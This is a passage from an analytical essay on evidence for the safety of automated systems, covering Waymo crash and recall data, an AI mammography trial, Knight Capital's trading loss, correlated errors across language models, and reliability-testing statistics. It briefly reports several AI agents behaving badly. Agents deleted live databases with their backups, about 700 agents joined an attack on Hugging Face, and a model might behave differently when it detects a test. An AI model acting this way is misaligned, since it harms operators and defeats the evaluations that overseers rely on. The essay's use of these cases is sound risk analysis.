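Koopman also warns that a software update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, and he thinks companies should restart the mileage count after each major update. This would leave very little data on each version. Still, the most recent figures are reassuring. Waymo (2026) reported results to the end of March that imply about 50 expected serious-injury crashes and 3 actual ones. Over the next three months and roughly 50 million miles, the expected number rose by about eight and the actual number apparently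 didn't rise. However, some police reports for those months may have been missing, and good results over one quarter don't show that the next update will be safe.

### Unusual mistakes at a low rate

Waymo's record also supports part of Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI makes different kinds of mistakes than people do. Zipper mentions self-driving cars that drove into floodwater or through a crime scene where police had drawn their guns. Liu estimates that about 95% of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations people find routine. A system can evidently make mistakes that a person wouldn't and still cause fewer injuries overall.

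This is possible partly because many of the unusual mistakes do little damage. A car that stops in the wrong place usually just blocks traffic, although that becomes more serious if a whole fleet stops at once. But in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. A human driver would probably have stayed where they were. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but here it made her injuries worse.

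### Deaths

Zipper reports that by January 2026 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates a rate of one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the US average of about one per 80 million.

Two deaths are too few to support that comparison. At the average US death rate, 127 million miles would result in about 1.6 deaths, and chance alone would produce two or more nearly half the time. The two figures also measure different things. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that involved one of its cars. The national figure also covers freeways and country roads.

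But the large reduction in serious injuries doesn't show whether deaths fell either, because deaths are only a small part of that category. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives NHTSA's 2024 rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo had three crashes in this category. If all three had been fatal, the category would still show a 95% reduction, even with no reduction in deaths. The two fatal crashes that Zipper mentions are presumably among the three.

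Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they come from the company's own simulations. Victor agrees that the mileage is too low for conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

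### The average driver or a careful one?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* asks whether a machine that is never any of these should get credit for beating people who are. In its simulations, Waymo uses a stricter standard called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Nobody can calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because official statistics don't record how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

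To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, careful drivers would have to have five to six times fewer of them than the average driver. To match even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, they would have to have six to seven times fewer of those. Some careful drivers may be that good, but the available data can't show how many.

The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city estimating how robotaxis would change its injury figures should use the average driver, since its streets contain drunk and tired drivers as well as careful ones. A sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should compare the robotaxi with other sober, attentive drivers. A developer deciding whether the software should have avoided a particular crash also needs this stricter standard, because a good average safety record doesn't excuse hitting someone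 whom any attentive driver would have avoided.

The city would also need to know whether robotaxis lead to more driving. Koopman argues for counting deaths per person instead of per mile, because convenient taxis might encourage extra trips. Waymo answers that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the break-even point depends on how much human driving its cars replace. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human rate, so 100 robotaxi miles reduce these crashes only if they replace more than 18 miles of human driving.

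### A randomised trial in breast screening

Waymo has to construct its human benchmark because trips were not randomly assigned to human or automated drivers. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI, so they could compare similar groups in the same programme at the same time.

Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The system also marked suspicious areas for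 the radiologists. The AI therefore replaced many second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

The main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was planned to test only whether the AI method was *non-inferior*, meaning that its rate was no more than 20% higher. It passed narrowly, because the top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase.

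The evidence of improvement is stronger on other measures. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (its sensitivity), with no increase in false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The sensitivity figures and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier may have helped. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore shows that AI can take over part of the radiologists' work with no large loss of safety and probably some gain in detection, but not how well the system would do alone.

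### Formulas and experts

Formulas and fixed statistical rules were predicting as accurately as experts long before modern AI. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the two on predictions about health and behaviour. On average, the formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate. Experts often did as well, but they did substantially better in only a few studies.

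Part of the reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Suppose a teacher predicts pupils' exam marks. Her predictions are right on average, but her mood and whatever she noticed last make them vary, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Her mean squared error is $0^2 + 8^2 = 64$. A formula that always predicts 5 points too many has a mean squared error of $5^2 + 0^2 = 25$. In this simplified example, the formula is more accurate than the teacher despite its bias.

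In studies that compared diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgement, the rules were seldom better, and a rule that clears more patients usually misses more disease. Formulas can also fail when one unusual fact matters more than everything else. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that uses a man's habits to predict whether he will go to the cinema. The formula may be very good, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction.

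Language models can take account of the broken leg if somebody mentions it in the prompt, but their answers can vary from run to run, which makes them less consistent than the formula.

### From taxis to general agents

In driving and breast screening, researchers could define a failure and count it. They also knew how many miles were driven or women screened, and they had a human failure rate in the same units. Waymo learns of most crashes at once, while feedback in the Swedish trial took two years. Any developer who wants to show that an agent is safer than the people it replaces will need the same kinds of evidence.

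The tasks were also limited. A robotaxi drives on public roads in chosen cities and can usually stop or ask a person for help. The screening system could score and mark a scan, but it couldn't send a woman home without a radiologist looking at her scan. The Replit agent, by contrast, could run a destructive command on a live database without a person checking it first.

A company could collect much better evidence about an agent with a narrow task, such as handling refunds. It could randomly assign requests to the agent or to clerks, as the Swedish trial randomly assigned women, and have auditors check a sample of the decisions without knowing who made them. The company would have to decide beforehand what counts as an error and record the cost of each one.

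If the agent did better, the company would have good evidence about how that version of the model handles that kind of refund with those permissions. It would have much less evidence about what the same agent would do with access to payroll or the production database. Waymo's 271.3 million miles on city streets are likewise limited evidence about freeways, although freeway driving resembles city driving far more than payroll resembles refunds.

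## What changes when one system acts faster and in many copies?

Waymo's crash rates are averages per mile, but the harm a system does in a day also depends on its speed and how many copies are running. Even at a low error rate, more actions mean more failures, and faster actions do more harm before anyone can step in. Copies of one system also share the same defects, so thousands may fail on the same day and overwhelm the people who deal with failures.

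### Volume

A person who makes 100 decisions a day with a 1% error rate makes one error a day. A system that makes 10 million decisions a day with a 0.1% error rate makes 10,000 errors, although each of its decisions is ten times less likely to be wrong.

If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and gets 10,000 wrong, whether that is worse than human error depends on who would otherwise do the work. At 100 decisions each, the same work would take 100,000 people, and at a 1% error rate they would make 100,000 errors. Replacing them with the system would remove nine errors in ten. The system adds errors only if nobody would have made those decisions without automation. Even when there are fewer errors, they may be harder to deal with. The 100,000 employees have colleagues and supervisors who can each correct an error or two, but a company that replaced them all might keep only 50 people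 to handle the system's errors, or 200 a day each.

Volume also turns rare failures into routine ones. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ independent actions is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

Suppose each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a certain kind of failure. Someone who makes 100 decisions a day, 250 days a year, will make a million decisions in a 40-year career and has a 37% chance of never failing in this way. A system that makes 10 million decisions a day will fail in this way about ten times a day.

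Regulators already reason this way. In October 2025 NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) because of media reports. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were then driving 2 million miles a week, a distance that would take a person driving 10,000 miles a year two centuries. The agency inferred from this mileage and its talks with Waymo that similar incidents had probably happened before, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents.

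### Speed

When a fault keeps producing bad actions until somebody intervenes, the total harm is

$$\text{harm before correction} = \text{rate of action} \times \text{time to notice and stop} \times \text{harm per action}$$

Suppose a wrong setting adds $20 to every refund. A clerk who issues ten refunds an hour costs the company $600 if the manager notices after three hours. An agent that issues 10,000 an hour costs it $600,000 in the same time. To keep the agent's loss to $600, somebody would have to stop it within 11 seconds.

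Stopping an AI system sooner helps only when harm builds up over many actions. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in one call, so a faster reaction would not have prevented the loss.

The best-documented case of harm at machine speed involved conventional software, not AI. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, led to a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

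Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally included a counter that stopped the small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the company installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and this code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

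When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order.

That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of about $115 each. A trader who entered one such order every ten seconds for 45 minutes would have lost about $31,000. The average loss per trade was modest, so the damage came from the other two factors in the formula.

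Knight had several chances to respond sooner. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account passed that limit. The monitoring screen lagged under the load and didn't show the limits at all.

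The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the system kept sending orders while the engineers looked for the cause.

The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Programmers had written the faulty rules, so investigators could trace the fault line by line afterwards, but that did not help the engineers during the 45 minutes. A learned system has no such rules to read, so finding the cause while it runs could take even longer. A company can avoid that delay by stopping the system first and looking for the cause later.

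### Copying

Suppose a company runs $N$ copies of an agent, and each has a probability $p$ of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is $Np$, whether or not the copies tend to fail together. The spread around that average does depend on this tendency, which statisticians measure with a correlation, $r$. It is 0 if one copy's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 if all copies always fail or succeed together. When every pair of copies has the same correlation, the variance of the number of failures is

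$$\text{variance} = N\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Each copy contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, and each pair of copies adds $2r\,p(1-p)$. Because 10,000 copies form almost 50 million pairs, the pairs can contribute more than the individual copies even when the correlation $r$ is very small. The results below are for 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Correlation between copies | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
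|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

A count of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 must come from many quiet days and a few very bad ones. Different patterns fit these figures. In one, no copies fail on 10 days out of 11, and about 110 fail on the other day. In another, about ten copies fail independently almost every day, but once in 100,000 days all 10,000 fail. Both have an average of 10 and a correlation of about 0.01. Someone who watched the second system for several years would almost certainly see only ordinary days and conclude that the copies were independent.

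Correlation increases the expected harm when failures have to share limited help, but not when each failure does the same harm regardless of when it happens. Suppose a repair team can handle 50 failures a day. If the copies fail independently, the team would almost never fall behind. In the first pattern, it would end the bad day with 60 cases still open. In the second, it would need about eight months to clear the backlog from a single day.

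Copies of a language model make different random errors but share the systematic ones. So the number that fail together depends largely on how many encounter the same trigger for a systematic error at the same time.

Copies may also affect one another once they start work, which can raise the correlation between their errors. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were in contact with one another during a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 took part in an attack on the company, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Treating agents as independent would lead to far too low an estimate of the likelihood of events on this scale.

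### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

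City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during San Francisco's December power outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a public hearing, gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city, so it is safer to count stoppages than cars, since one car could stop several times.

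People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, the engineering professor who questioned Waymo's crash comparison, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said it did not look like a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

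This can happen even when each car behaves as its designers intended. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need help once every 100 minutes, at random times, so the staff of a help desk receive about ten requests a minute. They can answer 20 a minute, so cars seldom wait long. In a power cut, each car asks for help every ten minutes, and the staff receive 100 requests a minute. The queue initially grows by 80 a minute, and after five minutes about 400 cars are standing still.

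Waymo adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and found that they worked in smaller power cuts. When a whole district lost power, the requests became the common cause of the stoppages. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge of requests it could handle now.

Human drivers also faced a common cause, the dark signals. Waymo attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to them, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. But a human driver decides alone when to go, without waiting for a call centre that thousands of others are ringing.

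### One defect in every car

Waymo's recalls show a different kind of common cause, a defect in the software that every car runs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed after the school-bus incidents, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect.

The fault came from the interaction of two pieces of software. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.

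Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case by the time the repair ended. None of these cars acted faster than a person would, but the fleet drove 2 million miles a week, or about 16 million miles over the eight weeks. For a system with many copies, the rate of action in the speed formula is that of the whole fleet.

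One bad software update put the same error into every Waymo car. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, by 5 December schools in Austin and Atlanta knew of 26 times the cars had illegally passed school buses. In one Austin case, a child was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

Waymo cars' errors at freeway closures came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026), citing a filing with NHTSA, reported that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. Twelve of these 13 cases happened on two days. Independent failures would probably have been spread over many more days, so several cars likely met the same closures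 and handled them in the same wrong way.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company might try to avoid shared defects by using models from several developers. This works only if the models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

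On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any link between them.

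Choosing another supplier helped only a little: on the 71-model leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched. If that continues, better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will happen together.

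Some of the agreement comes from the questions themselves. Question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, which people fall for too, and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study answered incorrectly. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of these the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. In most of the 160 cases, however, the key was right. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the odds of all 37 missing even one of 12,000 questions would be about one in 11 million. Part of the difference between that estimate and the study's result arises because some questions are much harder than others, but this also causes models to fail together.

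*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If the 15 models were independent and each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, since a user has to know beforehand which model will be best.

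Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models rank applicants' CVs and each firm interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere ($0.75^{20}$). When each firm used a language model picked at random from the study's 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been ranked low correctly, because any competent recruiter would rank a weak CV low. But an applicant whom one model undervalues can't count on the next firm's model to correct the mistake, even if a different company developed that model.

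### One fix for every copy

A large advantage of copying is that one repair can reach every copy. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company barred its cars that same day from driving where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The restriction covered all 3,791 vehicles, because Waymo owns them and could change their maps and weather controls remotely. Nobody could correct thousands of human drivers that quickly. The permanent repair was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

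This advantage outweighs the harm done by copying only if the operator notices and repairs the fault quickly. Suppose 1,000 clerks all misread a new rule, and each makes the same mistake three times before somebody corrects them. Together they make 3,000 errors. An AI system doing the same work makes the mistake 500 times a day until its operator finds and repairs the fault. If that takes two days, the system makes 1,000 errors, and if it takes ten, it makes 5,000. The system makes fewer errors than the clerks only if the fault is repaired in less than six days. The fault must also leave time for repair, which the deletion of the only copy of a database does not.

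Machines also leave better records than people do. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus case without the help of a police citation. In a later case, on 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, says the car sent remote staff a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past. If a human had been driving, investigators would have had to rely on the driver's memory to learn why the driver passed the bus.

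Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. Four went by while the Waymo car was standing still, and the fifth followed it. Human errors can therefore coincide too, perhaps because drivers follow one another's example. The case also shows that a software fix can't remove errors made by the people who assist the software.

Records are useful only if somebody acts on them, and Knight's 97 e-mails went unread. Knight also had a warning the year before, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its controls could stop other wrong orders.

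A repair or an ordinary update can fail everywhere at once. An update put the school-bus fault into Waymo's cars, and the repair reached them by the same route. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds, because the period before the repair lasted about two months and the period after it about a year. Most incidents could have come later even if they had become much rarer. But they did not stop, so the first repair was at best incomplete.

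Using several different systems would limit how much any one defect could disrupt. It would also lose part of the advantage of fixing every copy with a single repair, because each system would have its own faults to find. The studies of language models suggest that the systems would still share many errors.

When no repair is ready, the operator may have to withdraw every copy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after more of them entered construction zones, and that the company halted freeway driving throughout the United States. Passengers could still take a taxi with a human driver, but a company that had replaced all its refund clerks with copies of one agent would have nobody left to process refunds.

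## How much testing would show that a failure is rare enough?

A company that might have to withdraw every copy of an agent after one bad failure would like evidence beforehand that such failures are rare. Testing can provide that evidence if "rare" means 1 in 1,000 tasks and, at some expense, if it means 1 in a million. Testing alone would take far too long to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation regulators require.

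### The rule of three

Suppose a company tests a refund agent on $n$ requests and it never pays the wrong customer. The agent may still do so occasionally. If it has the same probability $p$ of failing on each request, and the requests are independent, its chance of passing the whole test is $(1-p)^n$. The company can rule out any value of $p$ that would make this chance less than 5%. The borderline value is

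$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests, a company needs about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the company needs about 4,600.

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

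Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that errs once in 2,000 requests comfortably meets the target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 requests without an error. For a 90% chance, it could err only about once in 28,000 requests. The company could plan a test that allows one failure, but would then need about 4,700 requests.

### Road deaths and aircraft

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The table also includes the invented refund target and the aviation target.

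| Failure | Limit to demonstrate | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 1 in 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests |
| Reported injury on US roads | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death on US roads | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years to reach three billion hours.

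The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. Waymo's cars have driven nearly that far, but they have been in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Their 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. The human rate would probably change in that time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

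The aviation target has to be strict because a fleet flies so many hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If one critical system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has other critical systems.

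### Why finding and fixing bugs is too slow

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

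Engineers usually fix the bugs they find in testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to see whether a program's record of improvement could replace some of the testing time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers had removed one bug, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time.

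Tests find the most troublesome faults first, so further testing improves reliability more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so testers can't assume that a repaired program is at least as good as the old one.

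Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record says about the future. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion without one.

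A developer's good reputation adds little evidence that a new product is reliable enough. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the process, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That leaves far too much doubt to support a claim that failures are as rare as one in a billion.

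Both papers claim that nobody could know from testing alone that a program had reached this level before using it for a very long time, though neither argues that such reliable software is impossible. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that a program's developers followed good practice, and don't require statistical evidence that the software meets the target.

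### Testing thousands of copies at once

A company can copy a software agent cheaply and test the copies at the same time, which few aircraft makers could do with their computers in 1993. The company needs 3 million tests without a failure to show that the refund agent fails less than once in a million requests. If each test takes a minute, 1,000 copies can finish in 50 hours.

This is a good reply for moderately rare failures. Butler and Finelli themselves accept that fast testing could work even for very rare failures if a system seldom receives an input and testers can run it much faster than it runs in use. But someone must also check whether each answer is right. Checking 3 million answers by hand at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

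Most testers therefore use a program or another model as the judge. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt had become whether the testing software and the judge could be trusted. They also said they had never argued for one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the evidence people can collect about each system.

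If a judge notices only half of all failures, $n$ tests with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below $6/n$, not $3/n$. If it always misses one type of failure, no number of tests can put a limit on how often that type occurs. A judge can also reject correct answers. If it wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000, it would report about 3,000 failures in 3 million tests of a perfect agent, and people would have to check them all. Benchmarks can easily have a higher error rate than this, as τ-bench's airline tasks did.

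### When 3,000 tests are worth only 30

The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Suppose the company runs 30 refund scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If the agent's errors vary randomly from run to run, the repeats add information. If its errors are systematic, the company has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this dependence in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown. This can keep an assessor from overstating reliability, but it can't recover the information that repeated tests lack.

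The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose the company tests only requests in English, but 5% of its customers write in Spanish. The agent could pass every test and still fail on every Spanish request, which would make its overall failure rate about 5%.

Updates cause a different problem, because the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a failure serious enough to kill someone would force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. Frequent updates also keep each version's record short. If the company handles 100,000 refunds a month and changes the model every month, even a month without failures can't show that a version's failure rate is below 3 in 100,000.

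Some evidence can still count after a change, but only with an extra assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for applying a clean driving record from autumn and winter to spring and summer. The assessor must supply a probability that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones. Researchers have proposed similar methods for new versions of a self-driving car, and some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

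A model could also behave differently because it detects a test, even without any plan to deceive. If training has made it especially careful when it sees invented names and a nearly empty database, it may do better in tests than with real customers. Suppose it recognises 99 tests in 100 and never fails on those. Only 30 of 3,000 tests then show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the limit on its live failure rate is again 10%. If it recognises every test, the company learns nothing about live failures. Checking a random sample of real work is a partial remedy, because the cases checked are no different from ordinary use.

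### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out what an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor gives each possible failure rate a prior probability, then raises the probability of rates that fit the results and lowers the others. But few people can justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and many choose a mathematically convenient one.

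Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level", and then uses the most pessimistic assumption that fits them. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the rate for human drivers, $p$. The most pessimistic assumption is that in the other 10% of cases the car's death rate is just above $p$, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

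The odds in favour of the car are then 9 to 1 at the start, and the assessor wants 19 to 1, which is a 95% probability. Driving $n$ miles without a death favours the safer car by the ratio of the two chances of doing so:

$$\frac{e^{-np/100}}{e^{-np}} = \frac{19}{9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles from the rule of three, but the saving comes almost entirely from the prior. If the assessor starts only 50% sure, the same calculation gives about 273 million miles.

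The evidence for the prior must come from outside the test. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests using research on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. For an agent that may receive any instruction in ordinary language, it is hard to see what evidence would justify 90% confidence that the agent is 100 times safer than required.

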